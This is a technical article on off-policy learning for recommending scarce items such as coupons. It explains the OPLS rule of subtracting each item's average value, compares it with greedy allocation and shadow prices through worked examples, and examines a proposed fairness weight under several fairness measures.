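# Individually best and population-wide allocation of scarce items in recommender systems

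## Recommending things that run out

A recommender system is software that chooses which of many items to show each user of an app or website. Unlike films on a streaming service, coupons, warehouse stock, restaurant tables and school seats run out. *Recommendation under Capacity Constraints* (Christakopoulou, Kawale and Banerjee, 2017) describes how an ordinary recommender fails with such items. If it sends a large share of its users to the same theme-park attraction, they have to queue. If it recommends the same jacket to nearly everybody, many of them find it out of stock.

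When an item such as a coupon is scarce, giving it to one user can leave none for another. A platform can take users one at a time and give each the item that is worth most from that user. Or it can compare each user with everyone else who might receive the item, and save it for someone from whom it is worth more. *Off-Policy Learning with Limited Supply* (Tanaka, Kishimoto and colleagues, 2026) develops a rule that makes this population-wide comparison. An appendix adds a parameter between 0 and 1 that moves the rule back towards the one-at-a-time approach, and proposes it as a way to make allocation fairer between users. The paper includes no experiments on this parameter, so it does not show whether the parameter makes allocation fairer or how much revenue it costs.

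### Expected reward and learning from logs

A recommender's *policy* is its rule for choosing which item to recommend. When a user arrives, the system has a context $x$ that describes them, with details such as their age and past purchases. The policy picks an item $a$, and the platform observes a reward $r$, such as a click or the money from a sale. Researchers call this set-up a contextual bandit, after the slot machine, because the platform sees the reward only for the item it picked and never learns what the others would have earned.

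The *expected reward* is the average payoff to the platform from giving item $a$ to a user with description $x$:

$$q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid x, a].$$

The *total reward* is the sum of the expected rewards over everyone served, or revenue when the reward is money. A standard policy is designed to maximize it.

No platform knows $q$ in advance. The direct way to estimate it is to show items to users at random and record the results, but *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (Takehi, Asami and colleagues, 2025) notes that such live exploration can be costly and risky. *Off-policy learning* avoids this by learning a better policy only from the platform's existing log of which users came, what its old policy showed them and what reward followed. It is called "off-policy" because the policy that produced the data is not the one the platform wants to learn.

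This mismatch is hard to correct because the log contains rewards only for the items users got. One remedy is to reweight the records. If the old policy offered a certain coupon to a certain kind of user one time in ten, and the new policy would always offer it, then each recorded case of that offer counts ten times. This works only if the old policy had some chance of offering every item to every kind of user, a condition known as full support. Where the chance was zero, there are no records to reweight. The other remedy, which Tanaka and colleagues build on, is to fit a prediction model $\hat q(x,a)$ to the log and let the policy use its predictions to choose items. This is simple and takes little computation, but the quality of the choices depends on the model's accuracy.

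The log from a coupon campaign at Mercari, an online marketplace where individuals sell to each other, gave a very misleading picture of the coupon's effect. Mercari took customers who had signed up four days earlier and had not yet bought anything, predicted how much a coupon would raise each one's purchases, and offered coupons to the 80% with the highest predictions. In the raw log, the customers the policy picked went on to spend less than the others, by about 17% of average spending. Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, attribute this to the policy, which tended to pick people who were unlikely to buy anyway. When they compared only customers close to the cutoff, where a small difference in the prediction decided who got the offer, they found that the offer raised spending by between 35% and 92% of the average, depending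 on how wide a band around the cutoff they used.

Scarcity further limits the logged data. An item with five units in stock can produce at most five records of someone taking it, so a platform may have the least evidence about the items it most needs to allocate well.

### Falling stock and the greedy policy

To handle items that run out, Tanaka and colleagues add two quantities to the standard set-up. One is the stock $s_t^a$, the number of units of item $a$ left when the user at step $t$ arrives. The other is a signal $c$, equal to 1 if the user's visit uses up a unit and 0 if it does not. In a shop $c$ is 1 when the customer buys. In a coupon programme it is 1 when the platform hands the coupon over. The stock at any moment is the starting stock minus the units already taken. If $n_t^a$ is the number of visits before step $t$ that used up a unit of item $a$, then

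$$s_t^a = s_1^a - n_t^a.$$

A reward counts only when the user takes a unit of the item, so the expected reward is the probability that they take one times the average reward when they do. For example, if a user would buy a jacket with probability 0.2 and the sale earns the platform 50, the expected reward is 10.

The *greedy policy* gives each arriving user the in-stock item with the highest expected reward for that user:

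$$\pi_{\text{greedy}}: \quad a_t = \arg\max_{a \,:\, s_t^a > 0} \hat q(x_t, a).$$

With unlimited stock and accurate estimates, no policy does better than the greedy one, because what one user takes doesn't affect what the next can have. When stock is limited, one user can take the last of an item and leave none for the next. The greedy policy checks whether an item is still available but ignores who else might want it.

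The objection predates the 2026 paper. *Resourceful Contextual Bandits* (Badanidiyuru, Langford and Slivkins, 2014) describes an advertisement that earns a lot per click but has a budget for only one click. A greedy system shows it to the first user for whom it beats the other advertisements. The paper argues that the system should instead wait for the user most interested in it, which requires comparing users, whereas a greedy policy compares only items.

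### Three users and three coupons

Tanaka and colleagues make the same point with an example small enough to work through by hand. A platform has one coupon for 30% off, one for 50% off and one for 70% off. Three users will each visit once, in an unknown order. The expected rewards are:

| | 30% off | 50% off | 70% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 80 | 250 | 200 |
| User 2 | 100 | 280 | 120 |
| User 3 | 60 | 100 | 70 |

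For every user, the 50% coupon brings the platform the most, then the 70% coupon, then the 30% one. The greedy policy therefore gives the 50% coupon to whoever comes first, the 70% coupon to whoever comes second and the 30% coupon to whoever is left. The total depends entirely on the order of arrival:

| Order of arrival | Gets 50% off | Gets 70% off | Gets 30% off | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
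| 1, 2, 3 | User 1 (250) | User 2 (120) | User 3 (60) | 430 |
| 1, 3, 2 | User 1 (250) | User 3 (70) | User 2 (100) | 420 |
| 2, 1, 3 | User 2 (280) | User 1 (200) | User 3 (60) | 540 |
| 2, 3, 1 | User 2 (280) | User 3 (70) | User 1 (80) | 430 |
| 3, 1, 2 | User 3 (100) | User 1 (200) | User 2 (100) | 400 |
| 3, 2, 1 | User 3 (100) | User 2 (120) | User 1 (80) | 300 |

If all six orders are equally likely, the greedy policy earns 420 on average. The best allocation gives user 1 the 70% coupon, user 2 the 50% coupon and user 3 the 30% coupon, for a total of 540. The greedy policy reaches this total in one of the six orders, and on average it earns 120 (22%) less.

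Most of the loss comes from giving the 50% coupon to the wrong person. It is worth 280 if it goes to user 2 but only 100 if it goes to user 3, yet the greedy policy gives it to user 3 whenever user 3 comes first, because 100 is the highest number in that row. In the order 1, 2, 3, the policy gives user 1 the 50% coupon and user 2 the 70% one. Swapping them, as the best allocation does, loses 50 on user 1 but gains 160 on user 2. The greedy policy misses this swap because it chooses user 1's coupon without looking at user 2's row.

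Each of the six possible ways to give three coupons to three users appears exactly once among the greedy outcomes. So when users all rank the coupons alike and arrive in random order, the greedy policy earns on average exactly what a lottery would. The estimates of $q$ serve only to rank the coupons, and the arrival order determines who gets which. If each user's most valuable coupon had been a different one, the greedy policy would have been optimal in any arrival order.

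The 540 is a reasonable target because a policy can reach it without knowing who comes next. A rule that subtracts each coupon's average value across the three users before comparing coupons reaches 540 whatever order the users arrive in. Scarcity still reduces earnings, since with unlimited coupons the platform would give everyone 50% off and earn 630. The 540 allocation also always gives user 3 the smallest discount, whereas under the greedy policy each user has an equal chance of each coupon.

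### Whose reward it is

The table doesn't measure what users gain. All three users would presumably choose the 70% coupon because it saves them the most money, but the platform earns the most from each of them with the 50% coupon. This is probably because the deeper discount gives away more margin than it brings in through extra sales. For user 2, the platform's payoff falls from 280 with the 50% coupon to 120 with the 70% coupon.

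In their fairness proposal, Tanaka and colleagues describe their number between 0 and 1 as a control on the trade-off between "individual optimality" and "global optimality". The individually optimal item is the one that brings the platform the most value from a given person, which may not be the best item for that person. In the coupon example, a shopper who wants the biggest discount is better off arriving second under the greedy policy.

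The Mercari campaign has the same split. A customer who received the coupon and made a purchase got 900 points, worth about $8.34, for later purchases. Mercari charges sellers 10% of each sale and bears the cost of the points, so the campaign pays for itself only if each dollar of points brings in more than ten dollars of purchases. Narita and colleagues estimated that it brought in between 80 and 134 dollars, with wide margins of error, and concluded that Mercari would profit from offering the coupon to more people. Here the company's interest and the customers' coincided. If the estimate had been eight dollars, Mercari would have had reason to cut the campaign back, however much customers liked the points.

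Other coupon research measures success in the same way. The main result of *SACO* (2025), a method for distributing coupons under a budget, is an average gain of 3.60% in platform revenue over competing methods. *Next Best Action* (2026) uses customer lifetime value, the revenue a company expects from a customer over the whole relationship. When coupons were capped at the company's historical rate, the best policy was highly selective about which groups of riders got them. Without the cap, coupons went to customers at every stage, from newcomers to regulars.

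### Earlier work on limited stock

Researchers had combined recommendation with supply limits for more than a decade before 2026. In *Bandits with Knapsacks*, Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2013) studied a learner that uses up fixed budgets as it tries out options, but their model has no information about individual users. The 2014 paper with the one-click advertisement added that information. In *Stock Constrained Recommendation in Tmall*, Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2015) addressed stock limits at the Chinese shopping site, but according to Tanaka and colleagues they did not use user features. Christakopoulou and colleagues penalised a recommender whenever the expected number of takers exceeded an item's capacity, but they worked with a fixed batch of users rather than users arriving in sequence.

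Tanaka and colleagues list these gaps and add, too harshly, that the bandit methods mainly deal with global budgets and are hard to compute. The 2014 model gives every resource its own budget, so it can represent a separate stock for each item, and *Contextual Bandits with Packing and Covering Constraints* (Slivkins, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2022) gives a computationally efficient algorithm of this kind. The bandit methods do differ in their data, because they learn by trying things on live users, which uses up stock, while Tanaka and colleagues set out to learn from old logs alone which user should get which scarce item.

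## Subtracting the average user's value

Tanaka and colleagues replace the greedy policy's comparison of expected rewards with a comparison of *relative reward gaps*. A user's relative reward gap for an item is the user's expected reward for it minus $\bar q(a)$, the average expected reward for that item across all users:

$$\text{gap}(x,a) = \hat q(x,a) - \bar q(a).$$

Their policy, OPLS (short for Off-Policy Learning with Limited Supply), gives each arriving user the in-stock item with the largest gap:

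$$\pi_{\text{OPLS}}: \quad a_t = \arg\max_{a \,:\, s_t^a > 0} \big[\hat q(x_t,a) - \bar q(a)\big].$$

The averages come from the prediction model that the greedy policy already uses, so the platform can work them out once, before anyone arrives.

In the example with three users and three coupons, the average expected reward is 80 for the 30% coupon, 210 for the 50% coupon and 130 for the 70% coupon. Subtracting these averages gives the gaps:

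| | 30% off | 50% off | 70% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0 | 40 | **70** |
| User 2 | 20 | **70** | −10 |
| User 3 | **−20** | −110 | −60 |

Before the subtraction, all three users had the same favourite coupon. Now each has a different one, so nobody takes a coupon the policy would give to someone else, and the total is 540 in every order of arrival. All of user 3's gaps are negative, but OPLS always recommends something, so user 3 gets the coupon with the least negative gap.

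### Comparing items within one user

OPLS doesn't necessarily send an item to the user with the highest expected reward for it. Tanaka and colleagues include a small simulation with three users and five items in which this is easy to see. The table gives their expected rewards, with the relative reward gap in brackets:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.799 (−0.006) | 1.011 (−0.063) | 1.047 (−0.524) | 2.521 (0.006) | 3.046 (**0.045**) |
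| User 2 | 0.329 (−0.476) | 0.494 (−0.580) | 1.683 (**0.112**) | 2.092 (−0.423) | 2.589 (−0.412) |
| User 3 | 1.287 (0.482) | 1.718 (**0.644**) | 1.984 (0.413) | 2.932 (0.417) | 3.369 (0.368) |

User 3 has the highest expected reward for every item. But when user 3 arrives, OPLS compares the five gaps in that user's row and picks item 2, where user 3 is furthest above the average. It gives item 5 to user 1, whose gap for that item is tiny but larger than user 1's other gaps.

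This trade is sensible because giving item 5 to user 1 and item 2 to user 3 earns 3.046 + 1.718 = 4.764, while the reverse earns 3.369 + 1.011 = 4.380. The paper reports that about 80% of item 5's stock went to user 1. It incorrectly attributes this to user 1 having the highest expected reward for that item, but user 3 has the highest in the paper's own table.

### Where the rule comes from

Tanaka and colleagues motivate the rule with a theorem about a simplified problem. Each item has one unit in stock, and all users rank the items in the same order, so item 1 earns the most from everybody, item 2 the next most, and so on. The proof also assumes that visitors are independent random draws from the same population and that every visitor takes the recommended item.

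Write $\mu_k$ for the average expected reward of item $k$ across the population. The greedy policy gives item 1 to the first visitor, item 2 to the second and so on, which amounts to a lottery, as in the coupon example. Its average total reward is therefore the sum of the averages:

$$V(\pi_{\text{greedy}}) = \sum_k \mu_k.$$

In the coupon example this is 80 + 210 + 130 = 420, which matches the average over the six orders of arrival.

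Now change a single decision. If the first visitor happens to be user $j$, the platform gives them item $k$ instead of item 1, and then goes back to the greedy policy. Two things change. The platform earns $q(x_j,a_k)$ from user $j$ instead of $q(x_j,a_1)$. Later visitors can now receive item 1 but not item $k$, which adds $\mu_1 - \mu_k$ on average. User $j$ comes first with probability $p(x_j)$, so the average gain is

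$$p(x_j)\Big\{\big[q(x_j,a_k)-\mu_k\big]-\big[q(x_j,a_1)-\mu_1\big]\Big\}.$$

The best possible policy $\pi^*$ earns at least as much as this altered one. This gives the theorem's result that $V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_{\text{greedy}})$ is at least this large for every user $j$ and item $k$.

The terms in square brackets are both relative reward gaps. For a given user, the second gap is fixed, so the bound is largest for the item with the largest gap, which is the item OPLS picks. In the coupon example, if each visitor is equally likely to be any of the three users, giving user 3 the 30% coupon instead of the 50% one makes the bound (−20 + 110)/3 = 30. Giving user 1 the 70% coupon makes it (70 − 40)/3 = 10.

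Tanaka and colleagues also point out that the bound is zero when $k = 1$, and conclude that some policy always does at least as well as the greedy one. This is trivially true, because the greedy policy is one of the available policies. The theorem also doesn't show that OPLS beats the greedy policy, because it covers changing one decision for one user, while OPLS changes the decision for every user.

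### Looking one step ahead at every round

The same formula implies a stronger result that the paper doesn't state. Under the theorem's assumptions, OPLS never earns less on average than the greedy policy.

Suppose the platform has some stock left and user $x$ has just arrived. If the greedy policy handled all the remaining stock, every unit would go to a random user, so the stock would be worth the sum of its averages. Call this sum $G$. If the platform gives user $x$ item $a$ now and then follows the greedy policy, it earns

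$$q(x,a) + G - \mu_a$$

on average. $G$ is the same whichever item the platform chooses, so the best choice is the item with the largest $q(x,a) - \mu_a$. This is exactly what OPLS picks, and it picks this way for every visitor.

Rollout is a standard technique that chooses each step by assuming an existing policy will take over afterwards. Bertsekas (2019), in *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the proof that rollout never does worse than the existing policy. His proof is for costs, but it also covers rewards with the signs reversed. The proof works backwards from the end. With one unit left, OPLS and the greedy policy make the same choice. Suppose OPLS does at least as well as greedy once the current visitor has been served, whatever stock is left. Its choice for this visitor is the best one if greedy takes over afterwards, so OPLS also does at least as well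 from this visitor onwards. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Online Assortment of Reusable Resources* (2025) uses a rollout policy as a comparison method for choosing which products to offer from limited inventory.

If each of three visitors in the coupon example is equally likely to be any of the three users, OPLS averages a total of about 487, against 420 for greedy. It gains 40 over greedy on the first visitor, about 27 on the second, and nothing on the third, because only one coupon is left by then. The OPLS average is below 540 because the same user can appear more than once.

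The argument also works when each item has several units, provided there are at least as many visits as units, so that every item runs out.

### When users disagree or don't buy

If users rank the items differently, the greedy policy no longer hands them out at random, and OPLS can do worse. Suppose three users each visit once, and the platform has one unit each of items A, B and C:

| | A | B | C |
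|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| User 2 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| User 3 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| Average | 9 | 6 | 3 |

The greedy policy gives A to user 1, B to user 2 and C to user 3 whatever order they arrive in, for a total of 29, which is the best possible. Under OPLS, user 1's gap is 1 for A and 2 for B, so user 1 gets B whenever it is still available. If user 1 arrives before user 2, user 2 gets A and the total falls to 26. The average for B is low because user 3 has no use for it, but B would otherwise have gone to user 2.

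The assumption that everyone takes what the platform recommends is reasonable for coupons but not for shops. Suppose a jacket earns the platform 50 whoever buys it, and the average customer buys it with probability 0.2, so the average expected reward is 10. A keen customer who buys with probability 0.4 has an expected reward of 20, which is 10 above the average. But if all the jackets will sell out eventually, selling one to the keen customer earns no more than selling it to anyone else. The correct amount to subtract is the value of a jacket times the probability that this customer buys one, which is 0.4 × 50 = 20 and leaves a gain of zero. OPLS subtracts 10 for every customer, so it overrates recommendations to some people only because they are more likely to buy.

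### The average as a shadow price

An item's *shadow price* is the reward lost from later users by using up one unit of it. A platform that had the right shadow prices could handle each visitor separately, subtracting each item's shadow price from the visitor's expected reward for that item and choosing the item with the largest difference. *Online Linear Programming with Replenishment* (2026) notes that researchers widely use such rules to allocate resources to requests as they arrive.

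OPLS works the same way but uses the average expected reward in place of the price. The average is a reasonable first guess at the value of a saved unit, because it is what the unit would later earn if it went to a random user. If the platform allocates saved units better than at random, they are worth more than the average.

Economists study the same prices in markets where each buyer takes the item with the highest value minus price. In the coupon example the platform does the subtracting and nobody pays these prices, but the arithmetic is the same. For the prices to produce the best allocation, the 70% coupon must leave user 1 with the most after subtraction, the 50% coupon user 2 and the 30% coupon user 3. *Computing Walrasian Equilibria* (2015) states the general result behind this test, which is that any set of market-clearing prices supports any optimal allocation. Only the differences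 between the prices matter here:

| Price difference | Minimum | Maximum | Difference between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% minus 70% | 50, or user 1 takes the 50% coupon | 160, or user 2 takes the 70% coupon | 80 |
| 50% minus 30% | 40, or user 3 takes the 50% coupon | 180, or user 2 takes the 30% coupon | 130 |
| 70% minus 30% | 10, or user 3 takes the 70% coupon | 120, or user 1 takes the 30% coupon | 50 |

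OPLS reaches 540 because the averages fall inside all three ranges. The ranges are wide here, and with different numbers the averages could easily have fallen outside them.

For example, suppose user 1's expected reward for the 50% coupon were 310 instead of 250. All three users still rank the coupons alike, and the best allocation is still the same, worth 540. But the prices of the 50% and 70% coupons must now differ by at least 110, and the averages differ by only 100. User 1's gap becomes 80 for the 50% coupon and 70 for the 70% coupon, so OPLS gives user 1 the 50% coupon if it is available when they arrive. Across the six orders of arrival, OPLS averages about 513, which is more than the greedy policy's 440, as the one-step argument suggests, but less than 540.

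Prices that reach 540 do exist in this altered example. *The Invisible Hand of Dynamic Market Pricing* (Cohen-Addad, Eden and colleagues, 2015) shows that when each buyer wants one item and only one allocation is best, some set of fixed prices produces that allocation whatever order the buyers arrive in. With several equally good allocations, fixed prices can fail. In the paper's example, Alice wants item a or b, Bob wants b or c, and Carl wants c or a, and each person values either item at 1. Whatever the fixed prices, some order of arrival leaves the third person with nothing they want, for a total of 2 out of a possible 3. Changing the prices after each sale fixes this, but the averages in OPLS stay the same throughout.

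A platform could compute proper prices from its logs instead of using averages, though averages are much simpler to compute. For buyers who each want one item, *Welfare in Envy-free Contracts* (2026) describes an efficient method that finds the best matching of buyers to items and gets the prices from the same calculation. *Do Prices Coordinate Markets?* (2015) finds that prices computed for one group of buyers still work well for a new group from the same population, provided buyers outnumber the types of goods and their valuations meet a mild condition.

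Prices also let a platform hold an item back in case a more valuable visitor comes later, when the current one would bring in less than every item's price. OPLS can't do this. With three coupons and thirty visitors who each accept what they are offered, it gives the coupons to the first three visitors and uses the gaps only to decide who gets which coupon.

### When there is plenty of stock

The average user's value for an item depends on the users but not on how many units the platform has, whereas a shadow price depends on both. If the platform has one 30% coupon and one 70% coupon, adding a 50% coupon raises the best possible total by 240, from 300 to 540. A second 50% coupon adds 60, a third adds 30, and a fourth adds nothing because only three people are coming. OPLS subtracts 210 for the 50% coupon in every case.

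With three 50% coupons, the greedy policy gives one to each user and earns 250 + 280 + 100 = 630. OPLS makes the same choices as before and earns 540. It gives user 1 the 70% coupon and user 3 the 30% coupon to save 50% coupons for later visitors, but nobody comes to use the two that are left.

In the market theory, every unsold item has a price of zero, because using one up deprives nobody. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from simulations of allocation policies, where holding capacity back creates value only if the policy later uses it.

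One remedy is to let the prices respond to demand. The method of Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni (2020), in *The Best of Many Worlds*, gives every resource a price and a target rate of use, which is the starting stock divided by the number of visits $T$. In its simplest form, the price of item $a$ after each visit becomes

$$p^a_{t+1} = \max\left\{0,\; p^a_t + \eta\left(c^a_t - \frac{s^a_1}{T}\right)\right\},$$

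where $c^a_t$ is 1 if the visit used up a unit of item $a$ and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. The price goes up when the item is selling faster than its target and down when it is selling more slowly. With three 50% coupons and three visits the target is one per visit. Sales can't exceed that, so a price that starts at zero stays there and the method gives everyone the 50% coupon.

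Balseiro and his co-authors prove that when visitors are drawn independently from one population and stock grows in proportion to the number of visits, the loss per visit compared with perfect hindsight shrinks towards zero. When a visitor arrives, the method needs their expected rewards, which a model fitted to logs can estimate.

*SACO*, the coupon method with a single money budget, also adjusts its price, $\lambda$. It chooses coupons to maximize revenue minus $\lambda$ times their cost, and searches for the $\lambda$ at which spending comes in just under the budget.

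### Separating the items that will sell out

Tanaka and colleagues handle plentiful stock differently. They sort items into those that will sell out by the last visit and those that won't. When a user arrives, the policy takes the in-stock item with the largest relative reward gap from the first group and the item with the highest expected reward from the second. It then recommends whichever of the two has the higher expected reward.

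To sort the items, the platform needs to forecast how much of each item the basic OPLS rule would use over all the visits. The full forecast takes too much computation when there are many items or visits, so the paper offers an approximation that assumes the policy recommends every item equally often. With $T$ visits and $|\mathcal{A}|$ items, each item then gets $T/|\mathcal{A}|$ recommendations, and multiplying by the average probability that a user takes the item gives its expected use. The printed formula sums these probabilities over users instead of averaging them, which would overstate use by a factor equal to the number of users. This looks like a mistake, since the full formula uses an average.

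With the average restored, the rough forecast for three visits and three kinds of coupon is that one coupon of each kind will be given out. If there are three 50% coupons, the platform predicts that two will be left, treats them as plentiful and gives one to everybody, earning the full 630. With the formula as printed, it would predict that all three will be given out, and would earn 540.

The correction doesn't work for every level of stock. The table gives the average total reward for different numbers of coupons when the three users arrive in random order. The full forecast and the corrected rough forecast sort the coupons the same way in all four cases.

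| Number of 30%, 50% and 70% coupons | Best possible | Greedy | Basic OPLS | OPLS with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 540 | 420 | 540 | 540 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 600 | 550 | 540 | 540 |
| 1, 3, 1 | 630 | 630 | 540 | 630 |
| 3, 1, 3 | 550 | 470 | 540 | 470 |

Tanaka and colleagues say that the extended rule consistently matches or beats the greedy policy under a wide range of stock levels, but in the second row it does slightly worse. One of the two 50% coupons is forecast to be left over, so the rule hands them out freely and they run out after two visitors. The rule also treats the 30% and 70% coupons as scarce when one of them will go unused. If user 2 comes last, the rule gives them the 30% coupon, worth 100, even though the 70% coupon, worth 120, is available.

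In the last row, the extended rule earns no more than the greedy policy even though the forecast is correct. Only the 50% coupon is scarce, so it is always the candidate from the first group. The rule compares its expected reward with that of the best plentiful coupon and subtracts nothing for scarcity, so the first visitor gets the 50% coupon, whoever they are. Whenever exactly one item is scarce, the extended rule is identical to the greedy policy.

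Subtracting a price from the scarce item before this final comparison would fix the problem. In the last row, any price between 50 and 160 on the 50% coupon, with no price on the other two, earns the best possible 550 in every order of arrival. In the second row, a price of 40 on only the 50% coupon earns the full 600.

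## The fairness weight from 0 to 1: what each user gets

The fairness weight β appears in a short appendix to the OPLS paper. It multiplies the average that OPLS subtracts from each user's expected reward:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \,:\, s_t^a > 0} \big[\hat q(x_t,a) - \beta\,\bar q(a)\big], \qquad 0 \le \beta \le 1.$$

At β = 0 the platform subtracts nothing and follows the greedy policy. At β = 1 it subtracts the whole average, which gives full OPLS. At β = 0.5 it subtracts half the average, so in the coupon example user 1's scores for the 30%, 50% and 70% coupons are 40, 145 and 135.

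Tanaka and colleagues write that fairness is "outside the scope" of their paper, but that the weight makes it possible to "ensure fairness across users". They don't define a measure of fairness or say which end of the scale is fairer. They probably mean the lower end, because they offer the weight as an alternative to focusing only on revenue, and they designed full OPLS for revenue. Whether a lower weight is fairer depends on how fairness is defined.

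### Measures of fairness between users

Recommender researchers have no single definition of fairness. In *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Rampisela (2026) distinguishes user-side from item-side fairness. User-side fairness concerns the people who receive recommendations, for example whether the system serves them all equally well. Item-side fairness concerns the items and their sellers, usually through how often the system shows each item. *Equity by Design?* (2026) measures the two separately, as consumers' benefit and sellers' exposure.

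Fairness to users and fairness to coupons can conflict. With three 50% coupons in stock, the greedy policy treats the users alike, but nobody gets the 30% or 70% coupons. Full OPLS still gives out one coupon of each kind, so it treats the coupons fairly but not the users. Since Tanaka and colleagues offer the weight as a way to be fair to users, it should be tested with user-side measures.

The simplest of these checks whether every user has the same chance of getting each item. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems*, call this recommendation parity and contrast it with equal utility, which requires every user to benefit by the same amount. They object to parity because it ignores differences in what people want. They object to equal utility because it lowers total utility whenever some users are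 harder to please than others, since the only way to equalize the benefit is to give the easier-to-please users worse recommendations.

They propose envy-freeness instead. A system passes if no user would do noticeably better with another user's recommendations:

$$u^m(\pi^n) \le u^m(\pi^m) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for all users } m \text{ and } n.$$

Here $u^m(\pi^n)$ is the benefit user $m$ would get from the recommendations meant for user $n$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Each comparison involves only one person's benefit, so nobody has to decide whether one person's satisfaction is worth more than another's. In the setting Do and colleagues studied, any number of users can receive the same item, so a system can avoid envy by giving everyone their favourite, but this is impossible when everyone's favourite is the same single coupon.

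*A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) defines max-min fairness as choosing the system under which the worst-off person does as well as possible. The survey also covers parity between groups, meaning that groups such as men and women get equally good results.

Other common measures of how unequal the results are include the standard deviation and the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and rises towards 1 as results become more unequal. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, scored seven recommenders on four datasets. The standard deviation mostly rated the more accurate recommenders as less fair, while the Gini index mostly rated them as fairer. Rampisela and colleagues also argue that a difference between two users matters more when the users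 are alike, and they propose a measure that multiplies each difference by the users' similarity.

When items are scarce, timing also matters. Arsenis and Kleinberg (2022), in *Individual Fairness in Prophet Inequalities*, study a firm that interviews candidates one at a time and must decide on each before seeing the next. A firm that hires optimally lowers its standards as the interviews go on, so a weak candidate has a chance only late in the process. A strong candidate does better early, before someone else takes the job. Arsenis and Kleinberg call a hiring rule time-independent if a candidate of given quality has the same chance of being hired in every order of arrival.

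Most of these measures need a figure for what each user gets. The expected reward is available, but it is the platform's payoff. For the coupons, the discount is closer to what the customer gains, although their savings also depend on how much they buy.

### Four jumps between 0 and 1

Tanaka and colleagues write that the weight lets a platform control the trade-off "smoothly". In the coupon example the results change in jumps. A user switches from a coupon $a$ to another coupon $b$ when β passes

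$$\beta^* = \frac{q(x,a)-q(x,b)}{\bar q(a)-\bar q(b)}.$$

User 1 brings in 250 with the 50% coupon and 200 with the 70% coupon. The averages for these coupons are 210 and 130, so user 1 switches from the 50% to the 70% coupon at β = 50/80 = 0.625. Changing β between switching points has no effect. The table gives each user's average expected reward when the three users arrive in random order, with one coupon of each kind.

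| Fairness weight β | Total reward | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 420 | 176.7 | 166.7 | 76.7 |
| 0.2 to 0.31 | 440 | 196.7 | 170 | 73.3 |
| 0.31 to 0.4 | 485 | 225 | 200 | 60 |
| 0.4 to 0.625 | 483.3 | 225 | 196.7 | 61.7 |
| 0.625 to 1 | 540 | 200 | 280 | 60 |

User 3 causes the first two jumps. At weights above 0.2, the rule gives user 3 the 30% coupon instead of the 70% one if they arrive second, which leaves the 70% coupon for whoever comes last. At weights above 4/13, or about 0.31, user 3 gets the 30% coupon even when they come first, so the 50% coupon always goes to someone who brings in more with it.

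At a weight of 0.4, the total falls slightly. If the 50% coupon is already taken, the rule now gives user 2 the 30% coupon instead of the 70% one. This matters only when the users arrive in the order 1, 2, 3. User 2's reward then drops by 20 and user 3's rises by 10. The last jump comes at 0.625, when user 1 starts getting the 70% coupon and leaves the 50% coupon for user 2. Nothing changes from there to 1.

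A platform with thousands of users would have many more switching points, so its total would move in smaller steps. The total could still fall in places as the weight rises, as it does here at 0.4.

In this example, lowering the weight makes the users' results more equal but reduces revenue. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 reduces the platform's total reward by 10% and raises user 3's average by less than 2. Lowering it all the way to 0 reduces the total by 22% and raises user 3's average by about 17. Most of the loss comes from user 2, whose average falls from 280 to 167.

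### The same weights under different measures

The next table applies several measures to the same five ranges. Envy here is the extra expected reward a user would bring in with another user's coupon. Before anyone arrives, it compares the users' lotteries over coupons, and after everyone has arrived, it compares the coupons they got.

| Measure | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.31 | 0.31 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.625 | 0.625 to 1 |
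|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index of the users' average rewards | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Largest envy before arrival | 0 | 5 | 25 | 23 | 50 |
| Largest envy after arrival (average) | 152 | 128 | 105 | 108 | 50 |
| User 3's average discount | 50% | 37% | 30% | 37% | 30% |
| User 1's reward, lowest to highest | 80–250 | 80–250 | 200–250 | 200–250 | 200 |

At β = 0 every user has a one-third chance of each coupon, so no user has reason to envy another before the visits begin. After the coupons are handed out, there is a lot of envy. For example, if the users arrive in the order 1, 3, 2, user 2 gets the 30% coupon and brings in 100, but would have brought in 280 with user 1's coupon.

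At β = 1, users 1, 2 and 3 always get 70%, 50% and 30% off. User 1 would bring in 50 more with user 2's coupon, and user 3 would bring in 40 more. This envy is smaller than what the greedy policy usually produces, but it is present from the start and never changes.

The table would be different if envy were measured by the discounts users receive, because the largest envy would then always be 40 points. Any allocation of these three coupons gives one user 30% off and another 70% off. Only the chances before the allocation can differ, and they are equal at β = 0.

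The rule doesn't take group membership into account, so parity between groups depends on who belongs to which group. If users like 1 and 2 made up one group and users like 3 another, the gap between the groups' average rewards would be 95 at β = 0 and 180 at β = 1.

### Luck of arrival, or the same person losing every time

When users arrive in random order, the greedy policy works like random serial dictatorship, a lottery in which people take turns in a random order and each takes their favourite from what is left (*Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice*, 2022). The only difference is that the platform chooses for each user, based on its own expected reward.

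The case for such lotteries is strongest when people want the same thing. If two people rank the items identically but receive different ones, they agree on who did better, and nothing in their rankings justifies the difference. *Breaking Ties among Equals* (2024) makes this point and notes that randomization at least gives such people the same chance at each item, even though their results differ.

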